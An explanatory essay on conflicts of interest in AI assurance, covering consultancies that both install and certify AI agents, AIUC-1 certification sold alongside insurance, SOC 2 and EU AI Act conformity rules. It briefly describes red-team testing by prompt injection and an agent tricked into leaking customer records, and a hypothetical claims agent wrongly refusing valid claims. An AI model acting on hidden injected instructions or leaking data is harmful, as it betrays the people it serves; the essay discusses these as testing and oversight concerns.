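Before a formal assessment, the insurer buys a readiness review to learn whether the system would pass. Deloitte's August announcement lists readiness assessments alongside "redesigning controls and processes". In this example, the reviewers notice that the system does not record who approved each payment. Reporting the gap and leaving the insurer to close it adds little to the self-review threat, but if the reviewers design the missing log, the firm has one more piece of its own work to assess.

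A separate team from the firm then tests the approval step. It draws 60 payments above $5,000 at random and finds that a person approved every one. This is good evidence. If 5 per cent of large payments had skipped approval, a sample of 60 would contain none of them only about one time in twenty:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046.

A partner signs an opinion that the controls worked as described.

However, nobody has looked at the claims the agent refused. The designers were worried about overpayment and built no check on refusals, so the testers had none to test. The opinion is accurate, but it doesn't help a policyholder whose valid claim the agent refused. An outside assessor might miss this too, but would have less reason to accept the designers' view of what could go wrong.

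The self-review threat applies only to work the firm did itself. If the insurer's staff had set up the passwords and access rights, the firm could give an opinion on them without reviewing its own work. It would still have a self-interest in keeping the client.

Readers of the opinion would probably learn little of this history. The Data Science for Social Good (DSSG) programme's *Assurance Report Template* is a published model for such documents. The assessor gives one of four ratings, the lowest for inadequate access and the highest for state-of-the-art practice. The standard text makes the organisation responsible for the AI system and the assessor, who must be independent, responsible for the opinion. The insurer's report could truthfully include the sentence about responsibility without telling readers that the assessor's own firm had designed the approval step. Adding a sentence that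 lists the firm's earlier work on the system would fix this with little effort.

### Which rules apply to an AI opinion

The firm in the example audits neither the insurer nor the developer. If it audited the insurer's accounts, strict rules would apply, including the bans on consulting for audit clients that the United States adopted after Enron. An alliance with a developer can cause similar trouble if the firm audits that developer, as it did in the ruling against Ernst & Young over its business with PeopleSoft, a software company it audited.

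Its opinion would instead fall under general assurance standards. PwC UK says its formal AI opinions follow standards from bodies such as the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose ISAE 3000 covers assurance on subjects other than past financial information. An American firm might issue a SOC 2 report, which covers controls over areas such as security and privacy. These frameworks predate the current AI services, and accountants use them for many other subjects.

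The independence rules for accountants' assurance opinions on AI systems are in the part of IESBA's ethics code that covers assurance other than financial audits. They let a firm install a system and then report on it if the safeguards are good enough. The firm itself judges whether they are, even though it could lose both fees. Auditors have no such discretion under New York City's Local Law 144.

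The technical standards are unsettled as well. Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models*, an article for IT auditors, reports a common view that no clear standard exists for AI audits, which makes some auditors reluctant to do them. ISO 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those who audit companies against ISO 42001. It covers a company's system for managing AI but not the assurance of individual AI systems, and it is not yet aligned with ISAE 3000 or SOC 2. An insurer could therefore hold a certificate for its AI management while its AI claims agent refused valid claims.

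A technology working group at IESBA examined what happens when accounting firms sell software tools. According to Accounting Today's *New technology means new ethical dilemmas for accountants*, the group warned that a conflict might arise even if the buyer only became an audit client later, because the firm could end up auditing data that its own tool had analysed. By the same reasoning, a firm that installs an AI agent this year, with no plan to assess it, has a self-review problem if the client asks for an opinion on it next year.

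Professional bodies issued several pieces of AI guidance in the autumn of 2026, but most of it was not about firms that both install AI and assure it. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that in October the American Institute of CPAs advised auditors on companies' use of AI in financial reporting and on their own use of AI in audits. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*, from November, also concerns the tools that firms use in their own audit and assurance work. The British regulator came closer to addressing the problem of firms selling AI.

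### The British regulator's warning

On 16 November 2026, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, published guidance on "insights" that auditors obtain with AI and other technology and pass on to the companies they audit. For example, an auditor's software might detect duplicate invoices and also show that one warehouse is unusually slow. Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*, reports that the guidance also covers auditors who give a client access to the technology so that the client can generate insights itself. Auditors had asked the FRC for help applying its ethical standard to such cases.

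Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, gives the fullest account. The FRC lists four threats: self-review, self-interest, familiarity and management. The first three also appear in IESBA's list. The management threat arises when an auditor's insights draw it into running the company. The self-interest threat may be greater when an insight comes from new or proprietary technology the client lacks, because outsiders may suspect the auditor is demonstrating the technology as a "basis for winning future work". Regular insights on subjects unrelated to the audit, perhaps including the slow warehouse, could make the auditor look too close to management.

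The guidance is milder than some of the coverage suggests. *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) presented it as a warning not to overhype AI to sell additional services, but the FRC banned nothing and added no requirements. It said that AI can improve audits, that auditors need not document a formal review of every insight, and that findings they must report under auditing standards do not threaten their independence.

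It also doesn't settle the insurer's case, because it concerns companies that a firm audits. But its reasoning still applies, because if a free software demonstration can make an auditor look like a salesperson, a paid installation gives outsiders a much stronger reason for suspicion. The FRC expects technology-derived insights to grow in number.

### The firms' case for doing both

The firms argue first that they have the expertise. EY says that deploying AI in its own assurance practice has prepared it to guide clients through the risks. Barton (2026), a Deloitte partner, writes in *Enhancing Investor Confidence in an Era of AI-Driven Innovation* that independent assurance has never mattered more, and that auditors are concentrating on the controls around AI that affects financial reporting. Lee White, head of the International Federation of Accountants, says in the paper by ACCA and EY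 that accountants already know how to evaluate systems and apply consistent frameworks. This is reasonable, at least for testing controls. Someone who has installed twenty claims agents probably knows better than a newcomer where they fail. But the firm that installed this agent need not be the one to assess it. The insurer could hire another of the Big Four with similar expertise, though that firm would need time to learn the system and would charge for it.

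Another defence is internal separation. PwC UK keeps its formal assurance "distinct" from its advice. Deloitte's Claude brochure comes from Deloitte Consulting LLP, while Barton works for Deloitte & Touche LLP, so the installer and the assessor may be separate legal entities. Separation makes it less likely that an engineer will assess her own code, but it does less to remove the financial conflict, since an unfavourable opinion could still lose a sister business its contract, and the assessors may know this.

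The firms also advertise integration. Rob Fisher, KPMG's global head of advisory, promoted an "integrated" approach and said that "deploying the technology and prioritizing trust aren't separate initiatives". PwC UK's assurance teams combine AI specialists with audit experts. If those specialists also work on installations, the installation and assurance teams are less separate than the service descriptions suggest. Clients cannot easily check who worked on what, and checking is even harder for readers of the assurance opinion.

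The firms can also cite their liability and their professional codes, which do not bind rivals such as software companies. Pragasen Morgan, EY's technology risk leader in Britain, told the Financial Times that no Big Four firm was ready to give complete assurance on an AI model, partly because models change over time and partly because a firm could owe large sums if a product it had assured failed. His caution suggests that liability restrains the firms.

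Liability restrains consultancies less when they narrow the opinion. If the firm had certified that the insurer's agent decides claims correctly, each wrongly refused claim would be evidence against the firm. If it certified only that the approval step worked as described, no number of wrong refusals would show that the opinion was false. In the earlier calculation, the damages from exposure (*L*) may be large, but the chance of exposure (*p*) falls as the opinion covers less.

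KPMG (2026) announced in August that an outside company had run more than 900 tests on one of its agent platforms and certified it against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Arun Rajappa, who manages risk at the firm, said, "We had it independently tested and certified." Although KPMG sells model testing, it saw value in an outsider's certificate for its own product. Its clients could reasonably want the same for systems that KPMG builds for them.

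A bundled opinion still has value. The firm in the example tested the approval step properly, so the insurer knows more than it did before. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* says that boards, auditors and regulators are beginning to ask how companies govern and test their AI, and it offers independent assurance as part of the answer. An insurer's board can take into account that its consultant also built the agent, but a regulator who receives only the signed opinion may not know this.

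### Has a bundled opinion proved wrong?

The firms' announcements, the Financial Times article and the coverage of the FRC's guidance describe no case in which a firm installed an AI system and gave it a favourable opinion that proved wrong. For now, the concern about the Big Four is based on incentives and on evidence from other fields, such as the emissions-testing stations that passed more cars when they could sell the owners other services.

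The lack of a known failure is only weak evidence that bundling is safe. Most of these services are less than two years old. Clients seldom have to publish an opinion, and those that receive a bad one have reason not to. Because the formal opinions mostly concern controls, harm caused by a system would not by itself prove an opinion wrong. Someone would have to show that a control had failed at the time or that the assessor should have noticed a missing one, which would usually require the firm's working papers.

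In a fairer test, a second firm would redo a sample of assurance reviews, some by firms that had installed the system and some by firms that had not, and compare how many faults each group had missed. The Big Four could run this test among themselves if their clients agreed to share the systems and reports.

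## Certificates for AI agents sold together with insurance

An accounting firm that gives a faulty AI system a good opinion usually loses money only if somebody finds out. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents, argues that it faces a more direct penalty because it also sells insurance on them. AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). Companies have a growing reason to want such insurance. The law firm Fenwick reports that in January 2026 an organisation that drafts standard policies for insurers introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability cover.

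### Who does what under AIUC-1

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser explains how the work is divided. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor selling the agent chooses an outside auditor, who collects evidence and writes the report. The vendor also decides which of its agents to certify, and AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a vendor could submit its lowest-risk product.

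The accounting and security firm Schellman was the first auditor AIUC accredited. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a certification process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first compares the company's policies and safeguards with the standard and helps the company fix whatever is missing. It then attacks the repaired agent, for example by hiding instructions in text the agent will read (prompt injection). The last step is an audit of the evidence.

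AIUC therefore tests repairs that it helped to make, which creates a self-review threat. Schellman says it only assesses, so it avoids this threat. But it needs AIUC's accreditation to stay in this market, which gives it a reason not to criticise AIUC's tests.

AIUC has recommended stricter separation to others. In its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, it advised banks to have a team that neither develops nor operates a high-risk AI system challenge the test plan and the thresholds for passing. AIUC could follow this advice more closely by keeping the staff who help with repairs out of testing, but the financial conflict would remain, as it does at the Big Four.

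The vendor pays for certification and can then buy insurance. AIUC apparently does not pay most of the claims. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, cites unnamed media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It describes an arrangement in which AIUC designs and prices the policies, a licensed partner such as Beazley pays the claims, and AIUC keeps a commission, possibly with a bonus when claims are low. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, also reports that traditional insurers back the policies. The first policy covers ElevenLabs' voice agents against data leaks and financial losses from the agents' false statements (hallucinations).

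### The joint offering with the accountants

In October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination of the vendor's controls. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). AICPA writes the criteria for SOC 2. It opened a consultation on changing them the same month (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

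The two parts look for different faults. Suppose a company sells an agent that answers customers' questions about their orders. A SOC 2 examiner might check that employees who leave the company lose their access to customer records. AIUC would test whether a caller can get the agent to read out another customer's order. One accounting firm can take part in both assessments. Sensiba (2026), which already did SOC 2 work, announced in November that AIUC had fully accredited it.

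AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, which matters because a vendor can quickly change an agent. AIUC advises banks to reassess a system when it gets a new model version, new instructions or new tools, among other reasons. An agent that gets a new model the day after a retest could run for almost three months before the next one. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

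Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the offering a promising step, though her firm sells these assessments. She adds that better methods cannot guarantee credible results unless assessors also demonstrate independence. She also says an evaluator that helped design the controls it reviews deserves scrutiny, and AIUC may be in that position.

### Would an insurer pass a faulty agent?

Zeltser compares AIUC with credit rating agencies, which take fees from the companies they rate. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) adds that the price and availability of the insurance depend on the audit results, so a vendor can save money by making its agent safer.

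Insurers relied on safety ratings long before AI. Lloyd's Register first classified the seaworthiness of ships in 1764, and Tech Monitor notes that insurers used the list to set premiums. An insurer that trusted an inflated rating could have to pay for a sunken ship.

The founders' argument is serious, because an insurer has to pay when the agent fails, even if nobody learns that the test was lax.

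How much carrying the insurance risk deters a certifier from passing an agent too leniently depends on the policy limit, the most that the insurer will pay. In an invented example, a certifier that also carries this risk finds that an agent can be tricked into leaking customer records. The fault has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing $5 million in valid claims against the vendor. The vendor refuses to fix it and will go to another certifier if the agent fails. The certifier charges $50,000 for certification. It would also charge a premium of $200,000 for a policy with a $5 million limit, or $60,000 for one with a $1 million limit.

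| | $5 million limit | $1 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| Certification fee | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Premium | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected claims | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Certifier's expected result if it pays the claims | Loss of $250,000 | Gain of $10,000 |
| Certifier's expected result if another insurer pays them | Gain of $80,000 | Gain of $59,000 |

With the high limit, the certifier should fail the agent. With the low limit, the policy alone would lose $40,000, but the certification fee more than covers the loss. Selling the two together can therefore make it profitable to pass an agent that an insurer without a certification business would refuse to cover. The temptation arises mainly when the vendor refuses to fix the fault, because a fix would let the certifier collect the same income with far fewer claims.

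The last row assumes that another insurer covers the claims and pays the certifier a commission of 15 per cent of the premium. A lenient pass is then profitable under either limit, and it is more tempting with the larger policy because the commission is larger.

The partner insurer can restore some of the incentive by paying the certifier a bonus for low claims or by ceasing to work with it after a large loss. In this example, with a 10 per cent chance of a claim, a lenient pass on the larger policy would be profitable for the certifier unless a claim cost it more than $800,000 in future income. A certifier that depends on one insurer might well lose that much. But the insurer would have to distinguish lax testing from bad luck, which is hard after a single claim. It could rerun a sample of the tests itself, and the $500,000 of expected claims on this policy would give it good reason to.

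Kvist told Insurtech Insights that leading insurers were confident in the certification-based approach. The insurers have money at risk, so their participation is stronger evidence than AIUC's description of its own incentives. However, it shows only that they expect to profit at the agreed prices and limits, and an insurer can profit from covering a mediocre agent if the limit is low enough.

### Harm that never becomes a claim

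So far the example assumes that everyone harmed by the leak recovers their full loss from the vendor, but many of the shoppers whose records leak may never learn which company was responsible, or may find a lawsuit too expensive. Suppose the harm is still $5 million but victims recover only $1 million. Expected claims under the larger policy fall from $500,000 to $100,000, and a certifier that carries the risk itself would gain $150,000 from a lenient pass. Raising the policy limit would not help because the claims never reach it.

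This weakness is greatest for harms to people with no connection to the vendor or its customers. AIUC-1 includes controls against using agents for cyberattacks and against threats to national security, but victims would often struggle to prove that a particular vendor was liable, so the insurance gives AIUC the least reason to test these controls thoroughly. Zeltser warns that a vendor may be able to satisfy requirements in this part of the standard with documents alone.

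Very large disasters raise a similar problem even when every victim sues. An insurer that caps coverage at $5 million pays no more for a billion-dollar accident than for a $5 million one.

Insurance also gives a company a reason to learn the truth about an agent, but not the same reason to publish it. An insurer that found the leaking records could charge a much higher premium, profit from the policy and still issue the certificate. The premium would reflect the risk, but the vendor's customers would usually see only the certificate. They could learn more by asking for the policy limit, the premium and any excluded harms.

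Mindgard describes the insurance as a separate product, so a company can get the certificate without buying a policy. AIUC faces no insurance claims for such a client, which puts it in much the same position as any other assessor paid by the company it assesses. The founders' reply to the credit-rating comparison therefore applies only to insured agents. The first policy dates from early 2026, so there has been little time to learn from claims whether certified agents fail less often than others.

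### Software that prepares the evidence and finds the auditor

Many companies use compliance-automation software to prepare for a SOC 2 examination. The software connects to a company's systems, collects evidence such as lists of who can open which files, and supplies templates for written policies. Some providers also introduce the customer to an auditor. The software saves a small company a lot of work, and it can check every employee's account where a person might check only a few.

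The introduction creates a conflict that does not appear in the auditor's contract with the client. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a software provider sends an auditor 200 clients a year, each paying $10,000. The provider advertises fast results, so it wants its customers to pass quickly. If one strict report had a 5 per cent chance of ending the introductions, it would cost the auditor an expected $100,000, ten times the fee for that audit. In the earlier formula, the business at stake (*N*) would be the whole stream of clients. A limit on the share of revenue from any one client would not prevent this dependence on the provider, since each client pays only 0.5 per cent of the total.

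Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. AICPA has responded through peer review, in which accountants inspect the work of other accounting firms. CertPro, a company that sells compliance services, reports that new AICPA guidance encourages reviewers to examine several SOC 2 engagements at firms that perform many of them. The guidance also encourages reviewers to look at how those firms use software platforms and templates, and whether auditors adapt their tests to each client's risks.

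Comparing several reports is a sensible way to detect copied work, because standard text that seems reasonable in one report may look absurd when it is repeated in twenty. It makes someone more likely to notice a careless audit, but it does not change the payments and introductions. AICPA also has a new interest, since a harsh finding about SOC 2 work could damage the offering it now promotes with AIUC.

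### Britain's plan for the assurance market

In September 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which covers how to improve assessors. The department counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024.

The department found that buyers could not easily judge the quality of what they were buying. Certifications for assurance skills existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. Assessors also struggled to hire people with the right mix of skills and to obtain information from the companies they assessed. The department wanted more joint research on testing methods and announced an £11 million fund for new ones.

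The department compared three ways to raise quality, including accrediting assurance firms and certifying particular processes, such as bias audits. General accreditation requirements would be hard to write because the firms offer such varied services, and few technical standards existed to support accreditation. Certifying processes could make results more consistent, but the department feared that a certificate would suggest agreement on best practice where none existed, and would make methods harder to update. It also cited cybersecurity certification, where approval took six months to a year on average and the cost deterred many firms.

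The department therefore judged that certifying or registering individual professionals had the most potential in the near term. It planned a consortium to develop the profession and a framework of the skills that assessors need. It did not propose to license professionals immediately, because a regulated professional body might be premature. The plan did not cover certification of AI products, so it would not govern a certificate like AIUC-1.

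This order makes sense if the main problem is incompetence. It does less to address conflicts of interest, because a well-qualified engineer can still work for the firm that sold the system she is assessing. Of the three options, only accreditation expressly includes impartiality in its definition. The accountants' body ICAEW nevertheless welcomed the roadmap's attention to assessors' independence and ethics. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) notes that building a profession can include codes of conduct and membership bodies as well as training. If the new profession's code barred members from assessing systems their employers had installed, and members who broke it could lose their registration, an engineer would have a personal reason to refuse such work.

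## EU conformity assessment and the bodies that perform it

Unlike Britain's roadmap, the European Union's AI Act covers the assessment of AI products. It requires a conformity assessment for systems it classes as high-risk, and it bars the outside assessors, called notified bodies, from designing or marketing such systems. But most sellers of the high-risk systems on the Act's list assess their own systems and declare them compliant, without needing a notified body.

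*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the rules as amended this year. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment, such as a medical device, or because of its use in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and justice. General-purpose models have separate obligations, which developers can meet by following a code of practice.

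### How a hiring tool gets its CE marking

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants by their CVs must use the procedure called internal control, because employment is on the list. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the text, which requires three checks. The company verifies that its quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products) meets the Act's requirements. It examines its technical documentation to decide whether the tool satisfies the rules, such as those on training data, human oversight and accuracy. Finally, it checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

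The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. Signing makes the company responsible for the tool's compliance, and it must keep the declaration for ten years. No outsider has to look at the tool before it goes on sale. New York's independence test would disqualify the company from auditing its own tool.

These duties fall on the "provider", the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. A consultancy that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a CV-ranking tool becomes the provider of that tool, so it may lawfully build the tool, sell it and declare that it complies. The chatbot's developer must give the consultancy documentation and technical access, unless the developer had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

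A provider can also pay another firm for an opinion on its AI system. But the EU AI Act's independence rules cover only notified bodies, so they don't prevent a firm that wrote half of the system's code from supplying that opinion.

If the provider later makes a substantial modification to the tool, the provider must assess it again. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, even if the tool keeps learning from new data.

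### How a biometric system reaches a notified body

Suppose another company sells face recognition to football stadiums, which use it to spot banned fans in the crowd. Biometrics is the only area in Annex III where the Act can require a notified body, and whether it does depends on technical standards.

These are harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. If the stadium company fully applies these standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, it may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. If neither exists, or the company applies them only in part, it must use a notified body.

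According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. If the standards are not ready when the rules start to apply, the stadium company will need a notified body. Once they are ready, the company can follow them and assess itself, so the standards will probably reduce outside assessment.

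The hiring company may assess itself even while the standards are missing. It then has to decide both what level of accuracy is appropriate and whether its own tool reaches it.

Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the stadium company applies to a notified body of its choice and declares in writing that it has not filed the same application with another. The body then examines the company's quality management system and the technical documentation for the face recognition system. It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant and necessary. If the company's tests do not satisfy the body, the body must run adequate tests itself.

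Access to the trained model is harder to obtain. The body must make a reasoned request, and can do so only after exhausting all other reasonable ways to verify conformity. This protects trade secrets, but it also means an assessor normally starts with the company's account of the model.

If the system fails, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the company has to retrain the system before applying again. If the system passes, the certificate lasts up to four years. During that time, the body carries out periodic audits and the company must report changes that could affect compliance.

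The ban on parallel applications makes it harder to shop for a lenient assessor, though a company could still try another body after a refusal. The Act also requires notified bodies to tell one another about certificates they have refused or withdrawn, so the next body would at least know that a competitor had found something wrong.

| System | Who assesses it | Who chooses the assessor |
|---|---|---|
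| Hiring tool, or any other use in the seven areas besides biometrics | The provider | Nobody: the Act prescribes self-assessment |
| Biometric system that follows all the standards | The provider or a notified body | The provider |
| Biometric system without full use of standards | A notified body | The provider |
| Biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where the notified-body procedure applies | A public market surveillance authority | The Act |
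| Biometric system built on the provider's own general-purpose model, where the notified-body procedure applies | A notified body acting for the Commission | The Commission |
| AI in a medical device or similar product | Whoever the product's own law requires | Usually the manufacturer, if it needs a notified body |

### Why the law lets most sellers assess themselves

According to *Recital 125* of the Act, lawmakers limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers' experience was in product safety, and the listed AI uses posed different kinds of risk. An engineer who knows how to test a lift cable may not know how to test a CV-ranking tool for discrimination. The lawmakers therefore made self-assessment the general rule outside regulated products.

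In a 2021 joint opinion on the draft Act, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor argued that high-risk AI should generally undergo third-party assessment before sale. NTIA's doubts about self-assessment support their position.

The lawmakers' point about experience is reasonable, but it is a better argument for a delay than for a permanent exemption. The Act lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas without new legislation. It must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. But few firms will hire experts in auditing hiring tools if no seller of those tools has to buy an audit, and the resulting shortage of assessors could then become a reason to keep the exemption.

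Self-assessment also has legal consequences that an ordinary marketing claim lacks. Public authorities can demand the documentation and order a system off the market, and a provider that breaks its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. These consequences increase the loss from exposure (*L* in the earlier calculation). The chance of exposure (*p*) depends on how many declarations the authorities check, and New York's experience with complaint-based enforcement is not encouraging.

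### What Article 31 forbids

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system it assesses. According to the European Commission's *Article 31* page, the body, its top management and its assessment staff must not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They must also avoid any activity that could conflict with their independent judgement, particularly consultancy. A body may still use an assessed system that it needs for its own operations.

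Article 31 restricts notified bodies even when they are not assessing their own work. A consultancy that installs hiring tools for banks, for example, could not act as the notified body for a stadium's face recognition system, even if it had no dealings with the stadium company. A notified body that passes tasks to a subsidiary or subcontractor must ensure that the other firm also meets Article 31's requirements. The national authorities that designate notified bodies may not sell assessments or commercial consultancy either.

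The rules are less clear about companies under common ownership. If a notified body's sister company sold the stadium system, the sister would have an economic interest in it, and the body would probably fail the test. If the sister sold only other high-risk systems, Article 31 does not expressly disqualify the body, although a regulator could object by citing the body's general duty to safeguard impartiality.

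Article 31 also does not remove the client's financial influence. The stadium company chooses the notified body, pays it and can switch to another when the certificate expires. The article does not limit the share of a body's income that may come from one client or require a change of assessors after a set number of years. It also omits a safeguard in the EU's 2008 model rules for product law, which prohibit tying the pay of managers and assessors to the number or results of their assessments. The rest of the Act does not fill these gaps, though accreditation standards may fill some of them.

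Under an exception added in 2026, the Commission, rather than the provider, chooses the notified body when a system supervised by its AI Office needs third-party assessment. The AI Office now supervises most systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms. The Commission is responsible for these assessments and entrusts the work to the notified body. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the provider pays the body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly.

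This arrangement lowers *q*, the chance of losing the client after a bad report, because the provider can no longer punish a strict assessor by hiring a different one. The assessor might still want other work from that provider. The exception will also rarely apply, because among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can need a notified body.

### The timetable and the supply of notified bodies

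The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for notified bodies, including Article 31 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and biometrics |
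| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for bodies already designated under certain product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

A system already on the market before the requirements apply to it can stay there without a conformity assessment until its design changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date is enough, so if the hiring company sells its tool to a single customer in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged tool to others in 2028 without a declaration of conformity. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

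When the European Commission proposed the postponement in 2025, it cited delays in designating assessment bodies. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of designated bodies, but it is unclear how many there were by late 2026. To speed up designation, the amended Act lets a body submit a single application under both the AI Act and a product law, if the product law provides for this. Meanwhile, bodies already designated under certain product laws may assess the AI in those products for 18 months, if their existing designation covered the main independence and competence rules.

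### The private rule for AI management certificates

Private certificates for AI management fall under separate rules. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how a company manages its AI, is voluntary, and a certificate against it does not replace either EU procedure. The hiring company might still buy one because large customers ask for it.

The certifiers' independence rules come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers bodies that certify any kind of management system, including those for quality and information security. The 2015 edition bars a certification body, the rest of its legal entity and any company it controls from offering management-system consultancy to anyone. Consultancy here means helping to set up, run or maintain such a system, for example by writing a client's procedures. General training is allowed if the trainer does not give company-specific solutions.

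The standard treats advice given to a client by a firm related to the certifier as a significant threat to impartiality. A recognised remedy is to wait at least two years after the advice ends before certifying the client. Individual consultants must also take no part in a former client's certification for two years. A certifier may not suggest that certification would be easier or cheaper if the client hired a particular consultant. This last rule addresses the kind of referral arrangement that has caused trouble with SOC 2 reports.

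ISO/IEC 42006 applies this framework to ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know. Accreditation bodies check certifiers against the standards and can suspend any that break them. Unaccredited certifiers are not checked this way, so a buyer has to look for the accreditation body's mark as well as the certificate.

The consultancy ban fits the AI case imperfectly because it concerns the management system. A firm that installed a client's hiring model but did no work on the client's management procedures has not obviously provided management-system consultancy. The certifier would still have a general duty to identify threats to impartiality, but that duty leaves more to the certifier's judgement than Article 31 does.

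### The breast implants that passed their audits

The best-known failure of a European notified body concerned Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. For years, PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, was PIP's notified body from 1997, and the failure did not involve any consultancy.

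TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system and the implants' design documentation. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the factory eight times and announced every visit. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and the related paperwork before the auditors arrived. The auditors did not test finished implants or inspect the business records that would have shown which gel PIP was buying.

In a hypothetical example, a factory that puts 300 grams of gel into each of 100,000 implants needs 30 tonnes of gel. Invoices for only 5 tonnes of approved gel would have exposed the fraud without anyone opening an implant.

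Inspectors from two public agencies, neither chosen by PIP, did better than TÜV Rheinland. The US Food and Drug Administration visited the factory in 2000 and sent PIP a warning letter about its manufacture of saline implants, a different product. In March 2010, after surgeons had reported ruptures, French inspectors found the industrial silicone, and the authorities took the implants off the market. But both agencies had public powers that TÜV Rheinland lacked, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who pays the inspector.

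A French court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud. Courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland also owed the women compensation, and that question took much longer to settle.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017, in a German patient's case, that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left compensation to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the patient's claim that year. In 2020 the German court held, in a health insurer's case, that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients for breaching its duties.

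A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

These disputes were mainly about what a notified body had to check. They did not establish that TÜV Rheinland had been lenient with PIP to keep its fees, and PIP deliberately deceived it. Still, the case is a reason not to rely on independence rules alone. A version of Article 31 that barred TÜV Rheinland from designing or marketing implants would have changed nothing, because TÜV Rheinland did neither.

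### What medical device law changed and the AI Act left out

The EU tightened its supervision of notified bodies in 2013 and adopted a new Medical Device Regulation in 2017, which has applied since 2021. Several of its rules directly address problems from the PIP case. Notified bodies must make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples from production. For the riskiest devices, which include breast implants, they must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material bought matches the number of devices made. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Experts from the Commission and other member states help assess notified bodies before they are designated.

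Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies under this regulation. Fewer bodies qualified under its stricter rules than before, and manufacturers struggled to get certificates in time, so in 2023 the EU extended the transition periods for many older devices to 2027 or 2028. The AI Act's lawmakers therefore had good reason to worry that notified bodies would lack the capacity to assess AI systems.

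Some of the lessons did not carry over to the AI rules. Annex VII requires periodic audits of AI providers but does not mention unannounced ones, and further tests during those audits are optional. AI in a medical device still goes through the medical device procedure, which includes unannounced visits, but the stadium's face recognition system does not.

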